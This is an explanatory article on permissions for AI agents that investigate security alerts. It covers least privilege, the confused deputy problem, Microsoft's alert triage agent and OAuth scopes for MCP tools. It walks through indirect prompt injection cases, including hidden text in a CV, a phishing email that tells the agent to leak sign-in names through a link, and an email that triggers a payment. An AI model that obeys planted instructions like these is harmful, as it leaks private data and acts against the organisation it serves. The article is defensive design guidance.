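# Tool permissions for AI agents that carry out investigations: open-source intelligence, API scopes and least privilege

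## What an investigation agent can reach, and why its reach is limited

An investigation agent is a language model that works on a case by choosing and calling software tools. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and investigate alerts, use such agents to read suspicious emails, search logs and query outside databases. Other investigators use them to gather open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from publicly or commercially available sources. The work often follows an investigation playbook, a written or coded sequence of steps for one type of case, such as a reported phishing email.

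Tool permissions determine which mailboxes an agent can open, which outside services it can query, and whether it can close an alert or lock an account. The usual guide for setting them is least privilege, a computer security principle from 1975 that gives a program only the access its task requires. This principle is harder to apply to investigations because nobody knows at the start of a case where the evidence is. The agent needs room to search, but much of what it finds is text that the suspected attacker wrote.

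### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text. To let it search a mailbox, a developer supplies, along with the task, a description of a search tool that gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, in its Claude developer documentation, describes what happens next. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The developer's application runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, together with the earlier messages. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. It receives each tool's description and results but not the code that runs the tool.

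The application also holds the credential, which may be a fixed key or an access token. An access token is usually time-limited, and its scopes name the permitted actions. A service checks the token before answering a request. For example, a mail server that receives a search request can confirm that the token is valid, but it cannot check the email, web page or log line that led the model to propose the search.

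Some tool calls bypass the organisation's own software. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and these calls usually finish before the application receives a record of them. An organisation that wants to inspect each request before it is sent has to run equivalent tools itself.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act. Reads are included because they need permission even when they change nothing. The review also separates the model's choice of a tool from the decision to allow it, which something other than the model has to make. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the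 Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

### Fixed playbooks and agents that choose

Long before language models could call tools, SOCs automated investigations with security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which runs fixed playbooks across security tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes these playbooks as predefined actions for specific events, such as isolating the machine where an event began. Another playbook might quarantine a message if a link's reputation score passes a threshold, and otherwise move on. The same guidance warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can act against normal activity and disrupt services. But an engineer can read the playbook and list every system it will touch.

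No such list exists for an agent that chooses its next step based on what it has just read. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the path that models and tools follow, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. It advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to keep agents for open-ended problems whose steps nobody can predict.

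*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes an intermediate design that sorts operational playbooks into three types. A deterministic playbook is ordinary code. A hybrid playbook has a fixed order of steps and calls a model only to interpret, classify or summarise. An agent-orchestrated playbook lets the model investigate freely within bounds, where it can read without supervision but needs a person's approval to write. A playbook can move towards the deterministic end as cases repeat. Promotion from hybrid to deterministic requires at least 50 successful hybrid runs, model classifications that agree at least 99% of the time, and human review of the code that will replace the model. Each promotion makes permissions easier to set, since fewer decisions remain open when the playbook starts.

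The argument for letting a model choose its steps is that alerts reveal very little. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 74 attack scenarios inside simulated companies. In one sample case, the agent receives a notice that an email filter flagged suspicious messages to an employee, plus that employee's address. It has to work out the rest from hundreds of thousands of logged events, many of them harmless but designed to look like attacks. Five agent designs found most of the indicators of compromise (the addresses, domains and links that belonged to the attack), with recall from 0.82 to 0.88. Their precision was only 0.61 to 0.72, so 28% to 39% of the indicators they reported were wrong. One design's precision fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when the volume of events was tripled.

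Those figures matter most for the last step of an investigation. A wrong indicator in a report wastes some of an analyst's time, but an agent allowed to block whatever it reports would cut off legitimate senders and websites. Practitioners disagree about how much that matters. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one participant called automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Each position is reasonable for some actions, since locking an account is easy to reverse but uploading a confidential file is not.

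### A phishing case in eight steps

Suppose an employee reports an email that appears to come from a supplier and contains a link and an attachment. An agent investigates in eight steps. The table sorts these steps by the access they need and shows where the sender or an accomplice could have written part of what the model reads.

| Step | Kind of access | Text the attacker may control |
|---|---|---|
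| 1. Read the reported email | Internal read | Subject, body, sender name |
| 2. Extract links and attachments | Internal read | Web addresses, file names |
| 3. Look up their reputation | External read | Titles and text of the linked page, if the service returns them |
| 4. Submit an unknown file for analysis | Disclosure to a third party | Text inside the file that the analysis quotes |
| 5. Query sign-in logs | Internal read | Fields that a visitor supplies, such as an attempted username |
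| 6. Look up who registered the domain | External read | Registration details that the owner typed in |
| 7. Write a case note | Write | Anything the note copies from earlier steps |
| 8. Close the alert or propose a block | Write | None directly, though the decision rests on all of the above |

An external read also sends information out. A reputation query reveals to the service which link the organisation is examining, and a link in a phishing email may contain the recipient's address. The table still separates these queries from disclosure because step 4 sends an entire document whose contents the organisation may not know.

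Reads need guarding as well as writes. Five of the eight steps change nothing in the organisation's records and put none of its files at risk. But as the right-hand column shows, most of the reads bring attacker-written text into the same context from which the model later decides what to upload, record and block.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a bug, an accident or an intruder, because a program that can only read cannot delete anything. The paper also treats each form of access as a separate permission, so permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it.

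The principle of least privilege assumes that somebody can state what the job requires. An engineer can do this for a payroll program or a fixed playbook. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why this becomes hard with agents. In its example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it access to nothing else in the user's session. But nobody can write that policy until the user has stated the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change again, when the model's context already holds text from strangers. Wiping the context would be safe but would discard useful work.

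The access an agent needs also changes during a phishing case, without any new request from the user. At first the agent needs to read one email. If that email reached forty people, the agent has good reason to check the sign-in records of all forty. Permissions that cover only the first email are then too narrow, but permissions set for the worst case would let the agent read every employee's records on every false alarm.

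Besides having too much access, a program can use access it properly holds on behalf of the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers gave a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write to files in the system directory where it was kept, so that it could record statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

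Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. The company first added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would then give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

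Least privilege alone would have protected the billing records but left the flaw in place. If the engineers had confined the compiler to the statistics file, a user could still have overwritten the statistics by typing that file's name. Hardy notes in an aside that any solution must protect the statistics file as well. Narrow permissions limit what an outsider can trick a program into doing, but the outsider can still trick it into misusing the permissions it has.

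Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent, also starting from an inbox. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Hardy's user had to type a file name into a field meant for file names, whereas here the request arrives as ordinary prose in a document the agent was supposed to read.

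### Instructions inside the evidence

Security researchers call this route indirect prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV with an instruction to approve it, and the tool does.

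Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, by using parameterised queries, which keep the database from treating the typed text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its user's instructions or by labelling outside text as data. David C still describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

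That worst case becomes serious when an agent's tools combine three properties that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identifies in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data the attacker wants and send it out. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen data. Willison gives the example of an MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts software code. The server combined all three properties by itself, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

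A phishing investigation has this combination from the start, whereas an ordinary office assistant may acquire it by accident as its owner adds convenient tools. The sign-in logs and the mailbox are private. The email being investigated is untrusted content, but filtering it out would end the investigation. Reputation lookups, file submissions and domain queries all send data outside.

Suppose the reported email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to check one more link whose address should end with the names of everyone who signed in that morning. A fixed playbook would extract the visible link, look it up and move on. An agent can query the logs at step 5, return to step 3 and submit the new link. If the reputation service loads the page to inspect it, the attacker's server receives the names as part of the address. Every call in the sequence uses one of the investigation's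 normal tools.

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. Vendors who fix such flaws usually close the outward channel. David C quotes a related rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied literally to the phishing case, the rule would halt the investigation almost at once, because the sender of the email has no right to see the sign-in logs. The rule becomes workable if the designer splits the job so that the model that reads the email body cannot reach the logs, and the part of the system that queries the logs receives only a few checked facts, such as an address and a time.

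Detection products are a weaker substitute. Willison distrusts those that advertise a 95% catch rate, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until an attempt gets through. Surapani and colleagues recommend model training as a first filter because it measurably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions. Training can't guarantee compliance, however, so they want a policy gate, which is software outside the model, to make the final decision to allow, refuse or hold each proposed call.

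Real attacks support this wider view. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on deployed agents and assistants, including Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and identified which classic security principles each one violated. Violations of secure information flow, in which data went somewhere it should not have, outnumbered violations of least privilege, and several of the systems leaked data through access they arguably needed.

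### Five levels at which privilege can narrow

Permission lists usually consist of tool names, which describe access only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels, all of which are useful in the phishing case.

**The developer chooses which tools the model can see.** At step 8 the agent needs a tool to propose a block. If the developer omits the tool that carries out a block, the model cannot call it, whatever the email tells it to do. This restriction is the easiest to write and audit, but it is blunt because every tool on the list keeps its full power.

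**Access to a tool can depend on whether the current step needs it.** Submitting a file at step 4 makes sense only if step 2 found an attachment and step 3 returned no verdict on it. Software can withhold the submission tool until both conditions hold. The agent then can't upload anything when an email has no attachment, even though uploading is a normal part of the playbook.

**Which arguments the tool accepts.** The hidden-text attack depended on a link that the model composed itself. If ordinary code extracts the links at step 2, and the lookup at step 3 accepts only those links, it will reject the one the model composed. This restriction hinders the agent little in this case, but it would hinder it more in an investigation where it has to follow a chain of redirects to pages that no email mentioned.

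**How much data comes back.** A sign-in query at step 5 can return the time, country and outcome of each attempt and omit phone numbers and session identifiers. The agent does not need these for its judgement, and they cannot leak from the model's context if they never enter it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data minimizer" that sits between a user's stored information and the agent and releases only what the task needs.

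The main agent can hand step 1 to a sub-agent that reads the email body, has no tools and returns a short structured summary. One of the five designs that Amouyal and colleagues tested similarly has a coordinator assign tasks to specialists in email, identity, endpoints and other areas, each with only the tools for its own area. Zhang and colleagues also discard the sub-agent when its task ends, so that a planted instruction cannot persist into the next case. The summary remains a weak point, because any free text in it can carry the attacker's words to an agent that does have tools.

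Setting permissions by hand for every case would take longer than the investigation, so researchers are trying to automate it. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. They caution that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may get broader permissions than the user intended. They also want developers to measure how often such systems wrongly refuse access and how much delay and work they create for users, as well as the attacks they stop. An agent that cannot open the log showing an intrusion will miss it, and analysts who get too many approval requests start to approve them mechanically.

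Permissions on individual calls also don't limit what an agent can learn by combining the results. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that reads a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of them discloses. An investigation agent's job is to make that kind of inference. Each query for sign-in records might be justified by a reported email, but a few weeks of those records could show when an employee travels and which nights they spend away from home. The review lists limits on such aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

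## Microsoft's alert triage agent and its permission list

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent handles much of the phishing case described above, including closing the alert, and Microsoft publishes the permissions it needs. The agent runs inside Microsoft Defender, which collects security alerts from an organisation's email, devices, user accounts and cloud systems. Microsoft introduced the agent in March 2025 as the Phishing Triage Agent and announced its general release later that year. In 2026 Microsoft extended it to identity alerts, such as an attacker trying a few common passwords on many accounts, and cloud alerts, such as a cryptocurrency-mining program on a company server. The permissions below are those Microsoft listed in May 2026, when both additions were still in preview, a trial stage before general release.

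### From a reported email to a closed alert

When an employee reports an email in Outlook, Defender creates an alert and the agent starts work without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent first assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can see which cases it is handling. It then examines the email using threat intelligence and information about the organisation. If it classifies the email as malicious, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it classifies the email as harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. In both cases it attaches a written explanation and a diagram of its steps.

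The model can reach a verdict in many ways, but it has very little freedom over what happens next. Because an engineer can list the possible outcomes in advance, as with a fixed playbook, least privilege is easier to apply to this agent than to one that can follow evidence anywhere.

The agent skips alerts that a rule has already closed, and Defender has a built-in rule that automatically resolves user-reported phishing alerts. Marcel_Graewer (2026) warns in a forum post, *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, that the agent's queue will be empty if an organisation leaves this rule on.

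### What the agent may read and change

Defender grants access through role-based access control. An administrator collects permissions into a role and assigns the role to a user or an agent. The role also has a data scope, which limits it to certain products. Microsoft lists these requirements for the triage agent:

| Alert type | Read permissions | Write permission | Data scope |
|---|---|---|---|
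| Email | Security Copilot, security data basics, email metadata, email content | Alerts (manage) | Defender for Office 365 |
| Cloud | Security Copilot, security data basics | Alerts (manage) | Defender for Cloud |
| Identity | Security Copilot, security data basics | Alerts (manage) | Defender for Identity, Defender for Cloud Apps |

Only email triage requires access to message content. An organisation that uses the agent only for cloud and identity alerts can withhold both email permissions. The agent will still read some text that attackers wrote, because a cloud alert can include a command that an intruder typed.

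Even for email, the list is wider than the task appears to require. Microsoft's reference page on Defender permissions defines "email content" as the right to view and download messages and attachments. It also lists a narrower permission that covers only emails users have reported as malware, phishing or junk. The agent triages almost exactly those emails, yet its documentation lists the general permission as required, without explanation. The agent may need the wider permission to compare a reported email with similar messages that nobody reported, but an administrator can't tell from the list whether it does.

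"Alerts (manage)" also covers more than the agent's documented job. Its holder can change an alert's status, but can also start automated investigations, run scans, collect packages of evidence from devices and edit device tags. Defender's permission list has no separate entry for classifying and closing alerts, so an administrator has to grant all of these together. In a guide to Defender roles, Microsoft describes "security data basics" plus "Alerts (manage)" as the minimum role for managing all alerts and querying any table in advanced hunting, Defender's tool for searching raw event data. So even the short permission lists for cloud and identity alerts amount to an analyst's working role, restricted by data scope.

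The list omits some of the most dangerous powers. Deleting email, releasing messages from quarantine, running scripts on a device and approving remediation each need a separate permission, and the agent requires none of these. The listed permissions also don't cover sending email or sharing files, which removes an obvious route for stolen data. In the phishing case, an agent with these permissions could close the alert at step 8 but could not block the sender.

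### The cost of a wrong verdict

An agent that can close alerts decides whether a person will ever look at the email. When it wrongly clears a malicious message, the alert leaves the queue while the message may still be in other employees' inboxes. An attacker who can influence the verdict, for instance by planting text in material the agent reads, can benefit without any further access.

The best evidence on the agent's accuracy comes from Microsoft, its maker. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial with 167 outside security analysts and 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent classified all 93 correctly, but on larger internal samples its precision and recall were both close to 80%, so it missed about a fifth of the malicious emails. In a sample from live operations, about 12% of reported emails were malicious. At those rates,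 1,000 reports would include about 119 malicious emails, and the agent would wrongly close about 24 of them.

Analysts working without the agent did no better, finding 79% of the malicious emails. The comparison supports using the agent on ordinary phishing reports. It is weaker evidence for using it on emails written to fool the agent, because the trial used a random selection of reported mail.

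Bono also tested whether analysts would catch the agent's mistakes. Since it had made none on the trial emails, he attached false "not malicious" verdicts, with plausible explanations, to emails known to be malicious. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit. But since analysts missed fewer attacks when they saw no verdict, an organisation could give them a random sample of closed cases with the verdicts hidden and compare their answers with the agent's.

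The agent's authority to close alerts also makes it useful. Microsoft advertises that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". But the trial measured correct detections per minute of analyst time, and the 6.5 figure applies to the sample on which the agent made no errors. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to analysts no longer reading the emails the agent had cleared. If an organisation required a person to approve every closure, it would lose most of the time saved.

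Microsoft argues in an FAQ on its early agents that a change to an alert's status is easy to reverse. An administrator can reopen an alert with a few clicks, but only after somebody notices that the verdict was wrong. If an employee enters a password on the phishing page before then, reopening the alert will not undo the theft.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Before the agent can use any of these permissions, it needs an identity in Microsoft Entra, the company's system for managing accounts and sign-ins. Microsoft offers two options.

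The recommended option creates a new identity just for the agent. The administrator then creates a role with the required permissions or picks an existing one from a list that shows only roles with at least those permissions. As Microsoft describes it, the list can include roles with more permissions than the agent needs, so the administrator still has to check for excess.

The alternative is to connect an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits. If the account belongs to a senior analyst who can delete email, the agent's identity has that permission too, even if its task doesn't require it. Microsoft therefore advises customers to set up a dedicated account with the minimum permissions and a recognisable name. An administrator who follows this advice gives the agent much the same access as it would have under the recommended option. The risk comes from reusing a working account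 without removing the permissions the agent doesn't need.

Security Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant for security staff, instead retrieves data on behalf of the analyst who asks a question and, according to Microsoft, cannot go beyond that analyst's own access. An analyst who lacks a role for reading incidents in Microsoft Sentinel, the company's log-analysis product, cannot see those incidents by asking Copilot. This prevents a junior analyst from using the assistant to gain someone else's access. However, it does not fit permissions to the task, because Copilot has an administrator's access even when an administrator asks a simple question. This approach also cannot handle a phishing report that arrives when nobody is signed in.

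These arrangements produce different audit logs. With a dedicated identity, each entry includes the agent's name, so an investigator can separate its actions from everyone else's, but the organisation must still record which person is responsible for the agent. With a shared user account, an investigator may see that the account closed an alert but not whether a person or the agent did it. With Copilot, the entry can include the name of the analyst who made the request, which makes responsibility clearer, although the model may have chosen the queries.

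This kind of confusion appears to be common. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Those agents work in software development, not in SOCs, but the effect on an investigation would be the same.

Microsoft records the triage agent's decisions, reasoning and actions in the audit logs of Purview, its compliance product. A written explanation helps reviewers assess a verdict but is weak evidence of what the software did. In its July 2026 guidance on agents, Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's response is useless for forensics. It recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the scope of that role, the resource, the action, the time and any user on whose behalf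 the agent acted. Each entry should also have an identifier linking it to related entries in other systems.

Many organisations lack records this complete. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 49% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed in ten markets said they could fully see and audit every action an AI agent takes. Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits when customers worry about uncontrolled agents. The wording of the question also made a large difference, as 84% in the same survey claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, according to *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026).

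### Why reviewers need the agent's permissions

Microsoft requires people who view the triage agent's results to have at least the same permissions as the agent. One reason is that a reviewer who cannot open the original email has to rely on the agent's explanation, and Bono's trial shows how persuasive a false explanation can be.

The requirement also protects the email itself, because the agent's explanation can describe or quote a private message. If anyone could read the explanation, a person without access to email content could learn what the message said by opening the incident, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

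Security Copilot has a permissions gap in its shared sessions. An analyst can send a colleague a link to a conversation, and the colleague can read all the results without the permissions needed to produce them. Microsoft gives the example of a recipient who can see device data from Intune, its device-management product, without having access to Intune.

Reviewers need every permission that an administrator gives the agent, so excess access for one agent can spread to the whole team supervising it. If the agent can read all email content, for example, its reviewers need that right too, including junior analysts who might otherwise have needed access only to reported messages.

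### How well the agent fits Microsoft's own guidance

The July 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and roles built around small tasks. The triage agent follows this advice fairly well. Its recommended setup creates a dedicated identity, and administrators can switch alert types on and off and change the agent's role to match.

It does less well on separating reading from writing. Microsoft advises using different roles or tools for gathering evidence and for acting on it, with extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion, export and privilege changes, but the triage agent's role combines reading and writing for all three alert types. If a separate component read the email and returned only a verdict, as in the split suggested for the phishing case, a deceptive email could still mislead that component but could not make it start scans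 or alter other alerts.

Of the guidance's recommendations, just-in-time elevation fits the triage agent worst. Under this approach, an agent keeps a minimal role and receives extra privileges only while a task needs them. Microsoft's product for this, Privileged Identity Management (PIM), lets a user activate a powerful role for a limited period. But the triage agent's user-account option is incompatible with PIM, because PIM does not support long-running background work. Microsoft instead recommends giving the account a distant expiry date and monitoring its sign-in status, since the agent stops if its authentication lapses.

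Microsoft states this restriction only for user accounts, but the same practical difficulty applies to a dedicated agent identity. Reports arrive at any hour, and the agent must read an email and update an alert for each one. In a large organisation, a role activated for every report would almost always be active.

Elevation could still be useful if it were tied to a single alert. When a report arrives, ordinary software could give the agent access to that one email and revoke that access after the verdict. Defender's listed permissions are not that fine-grained. The closest match is the permission for reported emails, which the agent's requirements do not include. For an agent that runs continuously, narrowing the scope of access would probably achieve more than limiting its duration.

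The guidance also recommends that organisations review permissions in combination, because roles that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. In its example, an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository looks harmless in each system but can correlate data across all of them. Access also often grows without anyone redesigning the role. For example, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role for a first project, then adds write access when it later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds.

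The triage agent can easily accumulate access in this way. An organisation might start with phishing and then switch on identity and cloud alerts as they become available. Each addition looks small because neither requires a new type of permission. But the data scope grows from email to user accounts and cloud systems, and the agent can then use one identity to combine the contents of an employee's mail with alerts about their sign-ins. A review of the cloud permissions alone would not reveal this.

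### Lessons that change later verdicts

Analysts can also influence which alerts get closed by correcting the agent's verdicts on emails, which the permission table leaves out. They explain each correction in ordinary language, and the agent turns the explanation into a lesson, stores it and uses it as evidence when a similar email arrives. In an example from Microsoft, an analyst tells the agent that emails from hrtools.com come from a training vendor and are not phishing unless the linked page contains malware.

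That lesson would prevent a stream of false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who broke into the vendor's email system and sent employees a link to a fake sign-in page, which can steal passwords without malware. An analyst can therefore weaken the agent's judgement for months with one well-meant sentence, without changing anyone's permissions.

The early version of the agent stored analysts' feedback without showing them how the agent had interpreted it. Microsoft now requires analysts to choose explicitly to teach the agent and lets them preview the lesson before saving it. The software also checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and does not conflict with earlier lessons, but these checks can't show whether the analyst is right about the vendor.

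Anyone with permissions equal to or higher than the agent's may teach it, and the documented procedure lets analysts save lessons from their own feedback without a second person's approval. Only a Security Administrator, a far more powerful role, can reject a saved lesson. An analyst who notices a colleague's mistake therefore has to find an administrator, and the agent keeps applying the lesson to new emails in the meantime.

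## OAuth scopes and tokens for investigation tools connected through MCP

Microsoft's triage agent works inside one company's products, where a single role limits what it can do. Many other investigation agents combine several suppliers' tools, such as a threat-intelligence database, a domain lookup service and a log store. OAuth is the standard way to issue access tokens for remote tools connected through MCP. It gives a program limited access to an account without revealing the password, as when someone allows one website to use their account on another.

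### How a client obtains a token

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software that connects an agent to them. A separate authorization server handles sign-in and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the specification, makes authorization optional. Where a remote tool server uses it, the process runs roughly as follows:

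1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it with status code 401 and gives the address of a document that names its authorization server. The refusal can also list the scopes the request needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred identifier is a web address where the client's developer has published a description of the software.
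3. The client opens a browser page, where the user signs in and approves or declines the requested access.
4. The browser returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, in a header and never in the web address. The tool server checks it each time.

Clients should request only the scopes they need, but they depend on the tool server to tell them which scopes those are. If the server's 401 response lists scopes, the client requests those. Otherwise, it requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to cover only basic use. If a developer publishes every scope the server has and the 401 response lists none, a client that follows these rules will request full access.

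The client must also name the tool server it wants to use, both when it asks for consent and when it collects the token. The tool server must reject any token issued for a different server, so a token for the threat-intelligence database won't work at the log store. The client also records which authorization server it contacted and compares that record with the issuer named in the response. This check, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists among the changes in the July revision, makes it harder for a hostile authorization server to trick the client into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one. That risk grows as an agent connects to more suppliers.

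MCP does not specify how long a token lasts. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, describes MCP access tokens as short-lived. When one expires, the tool server must return a 401 response. The client can usually get a new token without asking the user again if the authorization server has also issued a refresh token. Short expiry therefore limits how long a thief can use a copied access token, but it may do little to limit the agent, which can keep renewing its access.

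An agent may find halfway through a case that its token lacks a scope. The tool server then returns status code 403 and lists the missing scopes. The client asks the authorization server for those scopes plus all the ones it requested before, so that it keeps access it may still need. This procedure, called step-up authorization, has no matching step that removes a scope when the work is done. In the phishing case, an agent that gained permission to upload a file at step 4 could still upload files at step 8, after reading more text that the attacker may have written.

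An attacker can also use step-up authorization to request access. A planted instruction can lead the model to call a tool outside its current scopes, and the analyst then sees a genuine consent screen during a real investigation. In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a blog post for the log-analysis company Splunk, Baez suggests treating a request for broader permissions as one weak sign of trouble, weighed with others such as repeated refusals or an unfamiliar tool. When an agent handles reports at night, no analyst is available to approve requests, so its administrator must either grant the scopes in advance or let the investigation stop when it needs more access.

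### Why a server must not pass a token on

Tool servers often call other services to answer a request. A server that offers domain lookups, for example, might query two or three. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the client to those services, even though that would be the easiest way to query them. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use and may not pass on any others.

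Suppose an analyst connects an agent to a lookup server run by a small supplier, and the company's log store accepts tokens issued for that server. The supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could then use the analyst's token to read sign-in logs, even though the analyst agreed only to domain lookups. The log store's records would also be misleading, because they would show the analyst's authority but not that an intermediary had made the request.

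A tool server that needs another service should obtain a separate token for it. The second service can then identify the tool server, limit what it may do and revoke its access without affecting the analyst's. Separate tokens stop the tool server from passing on authority that the analyst granted for another purpose, but they do not eliminate the confused deputy problem.

### Keys in configuration files

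An MCP server can also run as a local program on the analyst's computer. If it communicates with the client through standard input and output, the OAuth process does not apply, and the server takes its credentials from its environment. The credential is often an API key, a fixed string that the analyst copies from a service's account page. The key typically works until someone revokes it. Any program that can read the file where the analyst saved the key can use it, including the agent if one of its tools opens local files.

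DomainTools, which sells data about internet domains, offers both kinds of credential for its MCP server. The company runs the server itself, but analysts who follow its setup instructions for API keys still store the keys on their own computers. To use a key with Claude Desktop, for example, an analyst has to install a third-party bridging program and save the key as plain text in a configuration file. Most of the other supported applications can read the key from an environment variable, which keeps it out of files that someone might share by accident but doesn't limit what the key can do.

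DomainTools' documentation states that API keys and OAuth give equal access to the server's tools. OAuth ties each connection to a person's sign-in but does not narrow what the agent can do. Access depends on whether an administrator has enabled MCP for the user and whether the organisation has bought the product required for each group of tools. An agent that needs only a domain's registration details at step 6 may also get website histories and searches across related infrastructure because the organisation pays for them.

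This coarse access is less dangerous than it would be in a mail system. DomainTools' server returns information about the internet, and none of its tools opens the organisation's own files. A misled agent could waste the organisation's query allowance or reveal which domains it is investigating, but the agent would need another tool to obtain private records.

A recognisable format makes long-lived keys easier to spot after a leak. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* describes keys with a fixed prefix and a checksum, which let automated scanners identify them in published code. Cloudflare also still supports an older type of key that gives full access to a user's account.

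### One scope for almost every tool

The open-source threat intelligence platform misp-workbench divides access much more finely. Each of its records, called an event, groups indicators from one attack or campaign, such as addresses, file hashes and domains. misp-workbench's *MCP Server* lists 25 scopes for 22 tools and a few supporting functions. The table groups all 25 scopes by use, and each scope's name begins with `mcp:`.

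| Use | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Search and read intelligence | `search_events`, `search_attributes`, `get_event`, `get_correlations`, `get_sightings`, `get_event_reports`, `search_event_reports` |
| Read reference data and statistics | `detect_indicator_type`, `get_statistics`, `get_tags`, `get_index_mapping`, `search_galaxy`, `search_taxonomy` |
| Read or run saved searches, called hunts | `list_hunts`, `get_hunt_results`, `get_hunt_history`, `run_hunt` |
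| Add information from other sources | `list_modules`, `enrich_indicator` |
| Write a report | `create_event_report` |
| Connect and list what is available | `config`, `list_tools`, `list_resources`, `list_prompts`, `get_notifications` |

A token with only `mcp:search_attributes` lets an agent check whether a suspicious domain is already in the database, but not open a whole event, run a hunt or write a report. The scope does not limit which indicators the agent may search for. One of the documentation's sample queries searches for items marked TLP:red, a label for information that only named recipients may see. No scope separates those items from public ones, so any limit on access to them must come from the user's account or the database itself.

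The `mcp:enrich_indicator` scope is broader than its name suggests. It lets the agent send an indicator to any available enrichment module, from location lookups to VirusTotal, an outside service that checks files and links. The scope cannot allow one module and refuse another, so an administrator would have to disable the unwanted module for everyone or add a rule that checks the tool's arguments.

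These distinctions are also easy to lose during setup. Authentication is off by default, and until an administrator turns it on, anyone who can reach the server over the network can call every tool, including the one that writes reports. With authentication on, the quick-start procedure generates a token that carries every MCP scope the user holds. The analyst saves the token in a configuration file, where it is exposed in the same way as an API key, although it does not give access to the platform's other API. To limit an agent to two or three scopes, an administrator following this procedure needs to create a separate account that holds only those scopes.

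### The phishing case in scopes

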